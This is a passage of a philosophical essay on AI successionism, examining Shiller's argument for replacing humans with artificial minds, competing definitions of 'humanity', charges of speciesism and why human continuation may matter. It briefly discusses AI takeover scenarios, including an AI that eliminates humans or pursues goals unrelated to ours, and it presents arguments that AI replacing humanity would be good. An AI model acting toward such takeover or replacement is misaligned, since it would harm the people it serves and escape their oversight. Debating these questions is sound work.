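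The Future Beneficence Principle depends heavily on the word "comparatively". If the benefit is a perpetual utopia, then nearly any harm to us is comparatively small, including harms that Shiller would never accept. Suppose people refused to be replaced, and a few years of compulsion would secure a million years of bliss. The principle would not rule out compulsion. Shiller's ban on force is a separate and sensible commitment, but it needs its own defence, in terms of rights or something like them. Torres's Truthdig article *A Tale of Two Extinctions* gives an example of what can happen without one. Efilists, a tiny movement, want all sentient life to end so that suffering ends with it, and one of their leading advocates says that if you could end suffering tomorrow, "probably anything is justifiable". Shiller wants a full world rather than an empty one, but for either goal, a limit on what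 may be done is hard to maintain if its only support is the size of the expected benefit.

In the example, giving 1% of the resources to a token population of 100 million humans reduces total well-being from 3,600 billion to 3,570 billion, less than 1%, and lowers the average by about a tenth of a point. Going from a human world to one that is 99% artificial would be a great improvement on Shiller's view. Replacing the remaining humans would be only a slight improvement, and it would make the species extinct. Under his principle, we should act when we can *greatly* improve the future with little sacrifice, so it supports a much smaller human population but doesn't apply to replacing the remaining humans.

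If humanity declined gently, with every couple having one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before. Starting from 8.3 billion people, the population would fall to eight million after ten generations, or about 300 years. If resource use per person stayed constant, 99.9% of the resources would by then have passed to the AIs. It would take roughly another 700 years to reach the last human being. Those 700 years would free only the remaining 0.1% of resources, but most of whatever is sad about the end of humanity would happen during them.

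A committed believer in the total view will not stop there, because even 30 billion points in every generation adds up to a vast sum if it continues forever. But this replaces the Future Beneficence Principle, which many people could accept, with the demand that we get as much well-being as possible out of every acre, and Shiller wanted an argument that did not depend on that demand.

Another reason to reduce the human share is to limit human power over AIs. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that our abysmal treatment of animals may bode ill for artificial minds with whom we might share the future and whom we might regard mainly as tools. If that is the danger, the remedy is to make sure that humans can't mistreat AIs, and a few million humans in small communities could hardly do so on any scale. Whether such an unequal arrangement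 could last is a separate question. Defenders of humanity shouldn't take much comfort in this, since going from eight billion people to eight million would be the largest change in our history, and those who remained would live much as pandas do now, on land that others had set aside for them. Still, this would not be extinction, whereas Shiller's thesis, as its title indicates, is about replacement.

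### Running the argument backwards

Shiller himself says that readers may take the central argument as a reductio, a proof that at least one of its assumptions is false because together they lead to an unacceptable conclusion. He thinks sceptics have three natural places to disagree.

They can say that artificial minds are impossible, or that we could never know whether we had made one. He calls this very reasonable, especially the claim that we could never know. But it doesn't answer the moral question, and he thinks anyone who finds the conclusion abhorrent is in a precarious position if they rely on it, because they might lose that excuse as we come to understand minds better.

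Or they can say that humans have a value that nothing else could replace. Shiller can't see what it would be. One candidate is naturalness, since by definition we can't build a product of undirected natural forces, but he thinks that treating it as a chief virtue is ad hoc. He also suspects that our attachment to our species is a bias, like attachment to one's own race or sex. However, Shiller looks for our value mainly in how well our lives go and how much variety we add. Anyone who values humanity as one values a particular friend doesn't value it for either reason, so his replies about optimal lives and heterogeneous communities won't persuade them.

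The remaining option, he says, is that we owe little to future generations, which he calls an extreme view with few adherents. It is extreme, but the procreation asymmetry doesn't commit anyone to it. Someone can think that we owe a great deal to the people who will exist and nothing to beings who will exist only if we make them. She might give away half her income to protect the people of 2150 from floods, and also hope that those people will be human. She may be wrong to hope for that, but it would be strange to call her selfish.

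## Could AI successors count as our descendants?

Philosophers who write about extinction disagree over what "human" covers. If machines that descend from us would be human in the sense that matters, *Homo sapiens* could die out without humanity going extinct, and a planet of machines could fulfil someone's hope that the people of 2150 will be human. If they wouldn't be, that planet is what she feared. Two people could agree on every fact about the machines and about how the last *Homo sapiens* died, yet disagree about whether humanity had gone extinct, because they disagree about who "we" are.

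### Definitions that let machines in

Nick Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life" because the biological idea of a species may not match what we have reason to value (quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post for Convergence Analysis). If our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with us, that needn't be a catastrophe. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), asks readers to count as humanity any "new kinds of moral agents" we create, because he finds humans special for responding to moral reasons. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, use "human" for both *Homo sapiens* and "descendants with at least comparable moral status", including non-biological ones.

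All three definitions include a species that slowly evolves from ours, but they differ on which AIs count. A highly intelligent machine that felt nothing and cared nothing for right and wrong could count as humanity under Bostrom's definition, but not under Ord's. A machine that felt nothing but weighed moral reasons and acted on them might meet Ord's definition but, if moral status requires experience, not Greaves and MacAskill's. A machine might instead meet Greaves and MacAskill's definition but not Ord's if it felt joy and misery as deeply as we do but understood morality no better than a baby does.

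Definitions of existential catastrophe also differ on whether our successors must descend from us. Taken literally, "Earth-originating" would include an intelligent species that evolved from raccoons long after we had gone. But Bostrom wrote in 2009 that the fate of such a substitute species would not strictly be part of humanity's future, which is why the Convergence Analysis post prefers to speak of humanity "or its descendants". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers a definition that does not require kinship with us: the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". She allows that, from an impartial point of view, even a competitor species we had no part in creating could replace us without catastrophe. She adds in a footnote that a takeover by unfeeling AI need not be a catastrophe either, if the AI went on to create large numbers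 of beings with good lives.

Counting digital descendants as human, as Bostrom's figure of 10^58 lives does, multiplies the number of future human lives by a billion in the estimates that Greaves and MacAskill use for a civilisation spread across the Milky Way. It also leads them to discuss AI takeover under the heading of "non-extinction" futures, even though the AI might eliminate human beings, because the AIs could be very numerous. They think the value of such a future would depend heavily on the AI's goals, and that it could be worse than extinction.

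Suppose Maria and Daniel both sign a pledge to prevent human extinction. Maria means the end of our species, while Daniel uses Greaves and MacAskill's wider definition. Someone then proposes that people stop having children while conscious AIs settle the galaxy. Maria sees this as planned extinction. Daniel can support it as the safest outcome for humanity, since no asteroid could then destroy all of us. The next proposal is a permanent worldwide ban on conscious machines. Maria votes for it, but Daniel may regard it as a disaster close to extinction, because it gives up nearly all the lives that humanity might have had. Each of them can keep the pledge while supporting what the other signed it to prevent. Someone who accepts the wide definition doesn't have to vote as Daniel does, but can't cite the pledge as a reason not to.

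### Definitions that keep machines out

Other writers use "humanity" to mean the human species. According to IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's website described an existential risk as one that threatens "our entire species". In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) focus on human survival because it is more concrete, and easier to agree on, than avoiding catastrophes in general. They ask whether humanity would be extinct if digital emulations of people outlived the last biological human, but leave the question open because they suspect the answer has little effect on most present-day safety work.

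They may be right about present-day work, but the answer affects their own argument about danger. They argue that a powerful AI that transformed the Earth without taking special care would probably make it unlivable for us. They note that we need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, whereas machines can operate under the sea and on Mars. An emulated person needs none of those things. If emulations count as humanity, humanity is much less fragile, and an AI could poison the atmosphere without causing an extinction.

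In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns argues that we should define humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". Uploaded minds and AIs don't meet this definition, whatever they achieve, because they don't have human bodies. Some living people wouldn't meet it either. She imagines a catastrophe that leaves one man and one woman who can't rebuild the population, a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason, and a world in which every life is wretched. She thinks humanity has ended in each case, even though *Homo sapiens* still exists.

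The wretched world is the hardest of these to accept. If a tyranny made everyone miserable for a century and then fell, her definition seems to imply that humanity went extinct and came back, when it is more natural to say that humanity survived. Her reason for including bodies is better. It may matter to *us* that human beings are the ones who reason and make art, even if it makes no difference to the universe. A definition can't settle whether we are entitled to care about that, because that is a question about loyalty to one's own kind.

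### What kind of thing are we?

One could instead ask what each of us fundamentally is, and then whether an AI could be that kind of thing. Sauchelli does this in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, using the two most popular theories in personal ontology.

According to *animalism*, you are a biological organism of the species *Homo sapiens*. You continue for as long as that organism keeps enough of its internal organisation, whether or not it can think. (Animalists disagree about what happens at death. Some think you then cease to exist, and others think your corpse is still you.)

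According to the *psychological approach*, you are a mind or self, and your body supports you but isn't you. If machines keep a body breathing after its memory and consciousness are permanently lost, the organism is still there, but the person seems to be gone. Many people also think that if surgeons moved your brain into another body, and the patient woke up with your memories and character, that patient would be you. This suggests that you continue to exist wherever your mind does. Versions of the approach differ over which mental states matter, how much of them has to last, and what has to connect them.

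Sauchelli then asks which theory suits people who worry about existential risk. Most of them would not want to say that we had gone extinct if environmental damage turned our descendants into a new species that still spoke some of our languages and enjoyed our art. So he defines a property, *H*, that belongs to any member of *Homo sapiens* and to any other biological organism properly related to that species. An animalist could say that having *H* makes something one of us. Sauchelli calls this view H-animalism, but he doubts that such an open-ended, either-or property could be our basic nature.

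He also argues against H-animalism with a thought experiment in which the environment decays so badly that people can survive only by replacing everything except their nervous systems with non-biological material. H-animalists would have to call this our extinction, even if the survivors later returned to biological bodies, whereas many people who worry about existential risk would call it a narrow escape.

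The psychological approach gives the more natural verdict, but it creates a problem for some people who warn about AI. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond human limits, often expect to live on as uploaded minds. If they are right, a threat to biological organisms isn't necessarily a threat to us, and they shouldn't define existential risk as if it were. They may also have to count an event that broke the continuity of everyone's memories as an existential risk, because it might end us all even if it left everyone in good health.

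The conditions for an AI to be one of us depend on the theory:

- *Animalism and H-animalism*: the AI would have to be a biological organism of the right kind. No digital system can qualify, however wise or human-like it is.
- *The psychological approach, if minds need biology*: the AI would need consciousness and the living tissue that supports it, though not necessarily human tissue. A hybrid that ran partly on neurons might qualify.
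- *The psychological approach, if functionalism is true*: functionalism is the theory that what makes something a mental state is the job it does, whatever it is made of. The AI would need whatever is crucial to our existence, such as consciousness and the right connections among its memories, intentions, plans and character. It could then count as one of our "exceptionally gifted brethren".

On the last of these views, we could outlive *Homo sapiens*. Sauchelli imagines superintelligent machines that try to save humans from an environmental disaster and fail, or that remain after an engineered pandemic they had no part in. Functionalists may have reason to think such an outcome better for humanity than an Earth with no successors, and Lavazza and Vilaça have proposed AI successors as a kind of insurance against our extinction. But if the machines had killed everyone, it would be no comfort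 that they were "some of us". Humanity would also survive if one country killed everybody outside its borders, but that would still be the worst crime in history.

Sauchelli doesn't argue for either theory. He ends by doubting that AI systems, at least current ones, can be some of us, because he isn't convinced that the laws of nature allow digital systems to have our kind of consciousness. They might still deserve moral consideration, as some animals do.

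Even if he is wrong about consciousness, the functionalist argument has a gap. On a psychological theory of survival, you survive until tomorrow if somebody tomorrow has enough of your memories, intentions and character. A newly built AI isn't continuous with anyone in that way. If it is one of us, it must be because it is the same kind of thing as us, as a newborn baby is. But if the kind is "conscious beings with memories and plans", then intelligent creatures in another galaxy are also some of us, and we can't go extinct while they are alive. Hardly anyone means that by "us". Something has to connect the AI to us in particular, and descent is the obvious candidate.

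### Children of our minds

In *Mind Children* (1988), the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec made descent central to his case for welcoming our replacements. Besides genes, we already inherit a vast body of culture, held in nervous systems, libraries and computers, and machines do more and more of the work of maintaining it. Moravec expected that machines would eventually repair, reproduce and improve themselves without our help. Culture could then pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, an event he called a "genetic takeover". In *Robot* (1999), he wrote that intelligent machines would grow from us, learn our skills and share our goals and values, so we could see them as "children of our minds".

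The economist Robin Hanson's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) urges us to free our artificial descendants to adapt to new worlds and choose what they will become. A reader of his blog post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* objected that a descendant in evolutionary biology is biological offspring, and that Hanson had not explained why anyone should care about the other kind. Only the second objection is serious, since people can use the word more broadly if they like. Genetic and cultural inheritance are often separate, as when an adopted daughter carries on her family's traditions but has none of its genes. Someone who says "descendants" without specifying which kind they mean may be transferring the feelings people have about their children to something else.

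People also confuse having descendants with surviving. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner. One guest recalled the host marvelling that his generation was the last that would need to think about procreating biologically, because people could upload their consciousnesses instead. If uploading worked, it would let the host survive, but it wouldn't give him a child.

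The researcher at the New York symposium who thought the human spirit would live on in AI seems to have assumed that training on human writing is enough to make an AI our kin. A language model is first trained to predict what comes next in a passage of text. To do this well, it has to pick up grammar, facts, how arguments go, and what a grieving widower is likely to write to his sister. In that sense, it takes in more of human culture than any person ever has.

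People have written down their cruelty as well as their kindness, and an AI trained on that writing can learn to predict both without acquiring either. A fraudster who studied his victim's letters for ten years might understand her better than her children do, but that wouldn't make him family. Companies then train their models further to behave in particular ways, which is more like raising a child. To find out whether that has worked, we have to look at what the model cares about, which we can't infer from the fact that it has read our books.

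The comparison with children is supposed to show that the machines would be ours, and to reassure us about what they would be like. A son who despises everything his parents stand for is still their son, but parents can normally expect some likeness, because he shares their biology and grew up among people who loved him. An AI could come from us without our having any such reason to expect it to be like us.

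Parents don't have to disappear when their children arrive, and adopting a child doesn't give a couple a reason not to have others. So even if we should think of AIs as our children, that would support coexisting with them at least as much as being replaced by them.

### Four successors

It helps to have particular successors in mind. Suppose that these four are conscious, if digital minds can be conscious at all.

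- *Ana* is a human being who needs new organs at sixty. Over the next eighty years, doctors replace everything except her brain with artificial parts.
- *Ben* has his brain scanned, which destroys it. A computer then runs an emulation that remembers his childhood and wants to finish his book.
- *The friend* is an AI that learned from human writing. It values honesty, friendship and music, and it cares what happens to others.
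- *The crystal-maker* is an AI that learned from the same writing. It understands all of it, and wants only to cover planets with a certain pattern of crystals.

| Who is one of us? | Ana | Ben's emulation | The friend | The crystal-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Earth-originating intelligent life** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Moral agents we give rise to** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if moral reasons don't move it |
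| **Descendants of comparable moral status** | Yes | Yes, if conscious | Yes, if conscious and a descendant | Yes, if conscious and a descendant |
| **Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing** | Not once her body stops being human | No | No | No |
| **Animalism or H-animalism** | Not once her original organism has gone | No | No | No |
| **Psychological approach, minds need biology** | Yes | No | No | No |
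| **Psychological approach, functionalism** | Yes | Yes, and he is Ben | The same kind of thing, but continues nobody | The same kind of thing, but continues nobody |
| **Lineage** | Yes | Yes | Yes, if learning from us is enough | Yes, if learning from us is enough |

Animalism implies the same conclusion about Ana as about the crystal-maker, even though Ana still phones her sister on Sundays. That is hard to believe, which is a reason to think that animalism, even if it is the right theory of what we are, doesn't determine what we should want from the future.

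The friend and the crystal-maker have the same status under the lineage view, because they had the same teachers, and under functionalism, because both have minds of the relevant kind. Yet if one of them were going to inherit the Earth, the difference between them would matter more than anything else in the table. Of these views, only Ord's distinguishes them, by whether they are moved by moral reasons. Moravec's own description of mind children would also distinguish them, because he expected the machines to share our goals and values as well as learn our skills. But the distinction would then depend entirely on their values rather than their descent.

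### Extending us or starting again

Ana and Ben are transformed human beings, while engineers built the other two as new minds. Torres uses the term "digital eugenics" for both routes, but distinguishes between them in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026). Torres argues that most people who hold the dominant Silicon Valley outlook want posthumans to take over from our species, but want them to be "extensions of us", people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds. AI successionists instead want machines built from scratch, which Torres says would displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island". Torres counts both groups as pro-extinctionists and worries that journalists who write only about AI successionism will give the impression that it is the only kind of pro-extinctionism.

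The distinction is useful, but the charge of pro-extinctionism doesn't always fit. One example is OpenAI's Sam Altman, who according to Torres thinks that we will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and who has signed up to have his brain digitised if he dies too soon. Another is Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has written that uploading might one day help humanity transcend its physical limitations, though he says it carries risks. Neither opinion implies that our species should end. Torres grants that one can in theory want posthumans to exist and humans to continue, but predicts that posthumans would find us useless and soon stop spending resources on us. If that prediction is right, people who want both are mistaken about what will happen, but they don't think that our extinction would be better.

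The prediction may also be too strong. If the first uploaded minds had living human grandchildren, they would have an obvious reason to keep some humans alive, at least until the minds had changed so much that they no longer cared about their grandchildren.

They might well change that much. Critch and Krueger mention Hanson's vision of an economy in which emulations modified and selected for usefulness do most of the work. After a thousand rounds of this, the latest version of Ben might have lost his memories, his sense of humour and his love for his children, but kept his skill at accountancy. He would still be an extension of us, with an unbroken line of descent from a human being, but the friend would be much more like the people we know. The friend isn't built entirely from scratch either, since nearly everything it knows came from human beings.

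### What matters in survival

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argued that what matters in survival is that someone in the future has enough of your psychology, and has it because of you, even if that person isn't you. In his example, surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into the body of one of his two identical brothers. Both patients wake up with his memories, character and plans. He can't be both of them, because they are two different people, and there is no reason to think he is one rather than the other. Strictly speaking, then, he has ceased to exist. But if only one half had survived the operation, most people who accept the psychological approach would say that he had lived, and Parfit thought that a double success could hardly be a failure. The relation that matters comes in degrees, and more than one future person can have it to the man.

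Parfit also thought that some questions about identity are empty. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. Once we know this, there is nothing more to discover about whether it is the same club or a new one exactly like it. Whether AI successors would be humanity may be an empty question too. If we knew what they had inherited from us, what they cared about and what became of the last people, any remaining disagreement would be about how to use the word "humanity".

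It doesn't follow that any successor with our values would count as our descendant. On Parfit's view, a stranger who happened to have your character would not give you what matters in survival, because the likeness has to come from you. Ben's emulation meets that condition. The friend has traces of millions of people but nobody's memories or plans, so it gives each of us almost nothing of what we want when we want to go on living. Our descendants in 2300 won't give us much of that either. A long chain of teaching, imitation and argument connects us to them, and each generation keeps some of the last one's concerns and drops others. The friend could be part of that chain, but the crystal-maker couldn't, because although it knows about all our concerns, it shares none of them.

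Suppose a plague is about to kill every human being, and we can choose who inherits the Earth. If the choice is between the crystal-maker and an unrelated alien species that values friendship, music and justice, it is hard to see why anyone would choose the crystal-maker just because we built it. If the choice is between that species and the friend, many people would choose the friend because it knows our songs and who wrote them. Descent therefore seems to matter, but only between heirs whose values we could live with. Both choices assume that humans are already doomed, and being glad of a good heir in that situation doesn't give anyone a reason to die.

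## Is it a prejudice to want human beings to continue?

At Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" (philosophers spell it "speciesist") for preferring humans to the digital life forms of the future. Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human, I fucking like humanity, dude." The quarrel apparently ended their friendship, according to a Business Insider report that opens Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). The accusation is serious because it likens a preference for human beings to racism. Musk admitted the preference but didn't explain why it wasn't a prejudice.

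### What speciesism is

Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher who did most to make speciesism a term of criticism, had animals in mind. He holds that equal interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. Equal consideration can still mean different treatment. A dog has no use for a vote because it can't understand voting, but its pain isn't less important because it's a dog's. A speciesist gives the pain less weight for that reason, as a racist gives less weight to the pain of another race.

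The principle applies easily to AI. Suppose a company learns that one of its systems is conscious and that a certain kind of training puts it in agony. If the managers continue the training because the system is only a machine, when they would have stopped for a human in the same agony, they show the prejudice Singer condemns.

Someone can hope that there will be people in a thousand years and still give a conscious AI's interests their full weight. A Welsh speaker isn't prejudiced for hoping that her great-grandchildren will speak Welsh, though she would be if she thought a Finn's toothache mattered less than her neighbour's. Danes and Norwegians are equals, but Danes have no duty to die out so that there can be more Norwegians. Likewise, even if digital minds are our equals, it doesn't follow that we should let them take over, though Samuel writes in Vox that Page thought we should.

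The two attitudes can conflict. If AIs already exist and need electricity to stay alive, a person who cuts them off so that humans can heat their swimming pools is discounting their interests, and love of humanity doesn't excuse this. But AIs that nobody has made have no interests to discount, unless merely possible beings have claims on us. The charge of speciesism therefore fits the mistreatment of actual AIs much better than it fits the wish for human survival.

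### Important to whom?

Successionists often ask us to view our species from far outside it. At the New York symposium, Faggella contrasted questions that tie our moral hopes to "23 chromosomes" with what he called the cosmic questions. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible, and he has written that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". From this perspective, loyalty to humanity can look parochial if other beings could carry consciousness further.

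Bernard Williams attacks this way of thinking in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay aimed at Singer's views on animals. Williams denies that there is any cosmic point of view. When nearly everyone believed that God was watching, it made sense to say that human beings were important absolutely, as the summit of creation or as its worst sinners. Without that belief, some people conclude that we are unimportant in the scheme of things. Williams thinks this is a muddle, because there is no scheme in which we could have been more important, and he thinks Bertrand Russell made this mistake when he lamented our tininess in a pitiless universe. Human beings are important to us, and Williams thinks that is all we need to mean when we put them first.

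A critic will say that "she's one of us" is exactly the racist's reason. Williams answers that racists have seldom relied on that reason alone. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about the intelligence or character of the people they oppressed. But if we hear that there are human beings in a burning building, we send help for that reason alone. Williams concedes that this difference doesn't prove the preference innocent, so he also challenges Singer's view that it is especially serious to kill a being that is self-aware and rational. He asks why those properties count if being human doesn't. If they count because we care about them, we care about being human too. If they count because a world that contains them is simply better, the argument relies on the cosmic point of view again.

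This is a good reply to Faggella, who has to claim that spreading the flame is better in itself, not just better for someone. It works less well against Singer, who can say that suffering matters to whoever is suffering, without appealing to the universe's point of view. Samuel makes a point like Williams's when she writes that value is "always value to someone. And we're valuable to us." But if AIs are conscious, each of them will be someone too, and they will be valuable to themselves. If there is no cosmic standard of value, neither humans nor AIs can claim to deserve the Earth more, and both have reason to want to go on, which is an argument for sharing the Earth.

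Samuel doesn't want humanity to stay as it is. She finds Pope Leo's call to "remain profoundly human" insufficient as a guide to the future because "human" has never been a fixed category. Farming, she points out, changed the shape of our jaws. She wants a humanism that helps us decide which changes to ourselves we should welcome. Someone with that view could accept brain implants and gene editing and still object to human extinction.

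Williams has another argument against impartiality. Utilitarians often correct for bias by imagining an ideal observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. Williams thinks that anyone who really did this, even for a few seconds, would find it an unendurable nightmare and would annihilate the planet if they could. Singer and Julian Savulescu both reply that an impartial observer would take in the happiness as well. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by recalling Ivan Karamazov, who asks his brother whether he would build a happy world on the torture of one child. Grau suggests that a sane and decent person who felt all the world's torment would get little consolation from its pleasures. Singer and Savulescu seem to be right, because a world can be unbearable to take in all at once and still be good on balance. But Grau's version of the observer doesn't help successionists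 either, since it would prefer an empty universe to one that AI had filled with minds.

### The benevolent aliens

At the end of the essay, Williams imagines that aliens arrive. If they want to eat us, we fight, and it would be crazy to debate their rights first. He then imagines that they are benevolent and reasonable, and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much "species-self-assertion" leads to instability, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams expects human beings to divide into collaborators and resisters. The aliens, who are fair-minded and know our history, might even conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Collaborators who have renounced the human prejudice may not want to go along with our removal, but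 they can't be sure that their reluctance isn't the same prejudice. Williams says the only question left seems to be "Which side are you on?"

Some successionists propose something close to this, with superintelligent machines in place of the aliens. Singer's answer, which Grau quotes, is "I'm on the side that does what is right". Singer thinks it far-fetched that a well-informed judge could ever find our removal necessary. But if it really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks we should overcome the tribal instinct and accept it. Savulescu says that self-interest might justify resisting even then. Grau rightly objects that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking whether someone without the human prejudice would have a moral reason to resist.

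Astral Codex Ten gives such a reason. If an alien fleet came to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources, we would be entitled to fight it, even if the aliens were more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams of their own. This would not be prejudice, just as Native Americans weren't being racist when they didn't want English colonists to wipe them out. Killing people and taking what they have violates their rights, whoever does it, and a third species with no fondness for humans could take our side for that reason. Williams's challenge is therefore a problem for utilitarians, who value rights only for their results, but not for everyone who believes in universal moral principles.

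To test loyalty to our species, we need a case in which nobody's rights are at stake. Suppose the aliens threaten no one. They show us truthful films of their wise and happy children and ask us to stop having children so that theirs can have the Earth. We are free to refuse. Many people would refuse, and the only reason they could give might be that they want there to be people.

### Loyalty in bad company

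A white nationalist may also insist that he wishes nobody any harm and only wants his race to continue. Most people find this repellent even if they believe him, yet they don't mind when a Basque hopes that Basque culture will continue. Williams uses the Basques as an example, and admits that such loyalties often come with lies and violence. But unlike the white nationalist, the Basque wants to keep a language, songs and a way of living together. A race isn't a way of living, and the belief that each race has its own precious character is false.

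Savulescu asks us to imagine discovering that half the people on Earth are made of silicon. We probably wouldn't be much bothered, and he infers from this that belonging to a species is morally arbitrary. Grau replies that we would still count the silicon people as human, because the ordinary idea of a human being is much older than genetics and doesn't depend on it.

That reply defends Williams but somewhat weakens the case for wanting *Homo sapiens* in particular to survive. If our silicon neighbours are human in the sense that matters, some AIs might come to be human in that sense too, and loyalty to humanity would then give no reason to oppose a future that belonged to them. But the silicon people must have had childhoods, fallen in love and grown old, because we would have noticed if they hadn't. Few of the proposed successors would do those things. Many of us may want to preserve a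 form of life in which people are born to someone, learn to talk, get hungry and look after their parents. An AI could read everything ever written about that life without living it. Wanting it to continue is much more like the Basque's hope than the white nationalist's.

So Shiller needs more than a resemblance to racism to show that our attachment to our species is a bias. The attachment's evolutionary origin doesn't help him much either, because successionism has a suspicious origin of its own. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that people who build AI feel a painful tension about what they are doing, and that ideas spread among them if they relieve this tension by making the builders heroes and the future good, as successionism does. These origins give both successionists and humanists a reason to check their reasoning, but they don't refute either view.

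### Wanting things to last

In *The Afterlife*, the lectures behind his book *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) tries to explain why the survival of humanity matters so much to us. By "afterlife" he means other people living on after we die. In his thought experiment, you will live to a normal old age, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks few of us would be indifferent, which suggests that we care about more than our own experiences. He also thinks few of us would weigh the end of joy and friendship against the end of torture and genocide before deciding whether to be upset.

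He says we would be dismayed because we want the people and things we care about to flourish. He sees something close to a conceptual connection between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. If a woman says she treasures her village's choir but wouldn't mind if it disbanded the day after her funeral, we may wonder whether she treasures it. Many projects would also lose much of their point. Cancer researchers might give up, because a cure could take longer than the time left, and even one found tomorrow would help people only briefly.

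The asteroid kills people we love, and that alone would horrify us. Scheffler therefore adds a case in which no one dies early but all humans have become infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, and he expects us to despair here as well. The people whose absence would trouble us are strangers who would have been born long after our deaths and could do nothing for us, so if our concern for them is selfish, it is an odd kind of selfishness.

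Scheffler says he is describing only his own attitudes and those of people who share them. He can't point to any mistake made by a man who would contentedly go on growing tomatoes after hearing about the asteroid. There might also still be enough worthwhile things to do that nobody's life would go badly. In that case, people would have reason to mourn the end of humanity, but their own lives would still have value.

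G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher who called himself a conservative about value, gives a more direct reason to resist replacement. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), he distinguishes caring about value from caring about valuable things. If you care only about value, you will give up any good thing for a slightly better one whenever the exchange itself has no downside. Cohen had kept the same worn-down eraser since he was a young lecturer, and wouldn't have wanted to swap it even for one exactly like it. That was a personal attachment, but he thought we should also be reluctant to lose things that are valuable in themselves, even when we could replace them with something better.

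Cohen thought a large enough gain could outweigh this reluctance, and he did not want to conserve injustice. His view implies that AI successors would not make up for the loss of humanity if they had only as much well-being as future humans would have had. They would have to do better, and his view doesn't settle by how much. It also applies to any valuable thing that exists, so once there are AIs with good lives, it gives us a reason not to replace them either.

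One critic of successionism makes a related point with a parable in an online essay. A man interrupts your walk in the woods to say he could build a much better forest out of plastic. Whatever you say you like about this one, such as the greenness or the birds, he can supply more of it. The critic thinks we can't list what is good about a forest, or about love, precisely enough to let a machine maximise the items on the list and discard everything else. A commenter objected that a better forest obviously wouldn't be plastic. Loggers have cut down 96 per cent of the old-growth redwoods on the American West Coast, the commenter said, and a forest with huge trees again and no ticks or mosquitoes would be a great improvement.

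The parable works against people who want to fill the universe with complexity or some other quantity, but not against Shiller, whose artificial creatures could have love affairs and neuroses. Resisting Shiller's view requires Cohen's claim that a thing can be worth keeping even when something better could replace it. The commenter came close to accepting that claim, since he wouldn't want his superforest to replace every forest on Earth, but his reason was that variety is valuable.

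Johann Frick, in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), holds that humanity has final value because of traits such as its capacity for language and reason, its response to moral reasons, and its art and science. In his view, the right response to that value is to keep humanity in existence, which doesn't mean making as many people as possible. Similarly, someone who values tigers wants tigers to continue to exist but needn't want as many as possible.

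However, AIs could have nearly all the capacities on Frick's list. If those capacities are valuable in themselves, AI successors could preserve the value without us. If they only explain why humanity is worth valuing, humanity may still be irreplaceable, as a friend is even though other people are just as witty and kind. The second reading is closer to how people value things they love. But even on that reading, Shiller's token population might be enough to preserve what matters.

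### Could AIs be our afterlife?

Scheffler's two cases leave nobody to come after us, so they don't tell us how we should feel if AIs took over our projects. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that AIs could give us the afterlife that Scheffler says we need, and perhaps a better one. His argument is about meaning in the lives of people alive now:

1. The lives that continue after ours are an important source of meaning in our own.
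2. We have reason to pursue projects that make it more likely that such lives will continue.
3. Artificial offspring are more likely than biological ones to continue what we value.
4. So we have reason to create them.

Danaher uses "artificial offspring" to mean beings like Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who share much of our outlook but not our frailty. They wouldn't need oxygen or water, and they could live long enough to travel between the stars, so they could survive the death of the sun. They might also be better at science, and no woman would have to bear the burdens of pregnancy to produce them. He thinks genes don't matter here, because in the infertility case we despair over the absence of strangers' children as well as our own. In his view, we want someone to share our values and care about similar projects.

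Mark Johnston has objected that Scheffler's view makes life a Ponzi scheme, in which each generation depends on the next for its meaning and the last has no one to depend on. Danaher is not sure the objection succeeds, but he thinks creating longer-lasting offspring is a sensible precaution in case it does.

He says in a footnote that it is "very important" that these beings not be drastically different from us. Their abilities should be within the human range or slightly beyond it, or they might stop caring about what we care about. Faggella wants the opposite, an intelligence so far above ours that it would have better things to care about. Such a being might do other things for the universe, but it would not give us Danaher's afterlife.

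Danaher tests his view with a variation on the asteroid case. Suppose the next generation will consist entirely of beings like Data, and a meteor or a computer virus will destroy them all thirty days after you die. He expects this to cause much the same despair, and concludes that we can be just as invested in them. But the disaster comes after androids have replaced human beings, so the case doesn't show whether we would mind being replaced. It shows only that having such successors would be better than having none.

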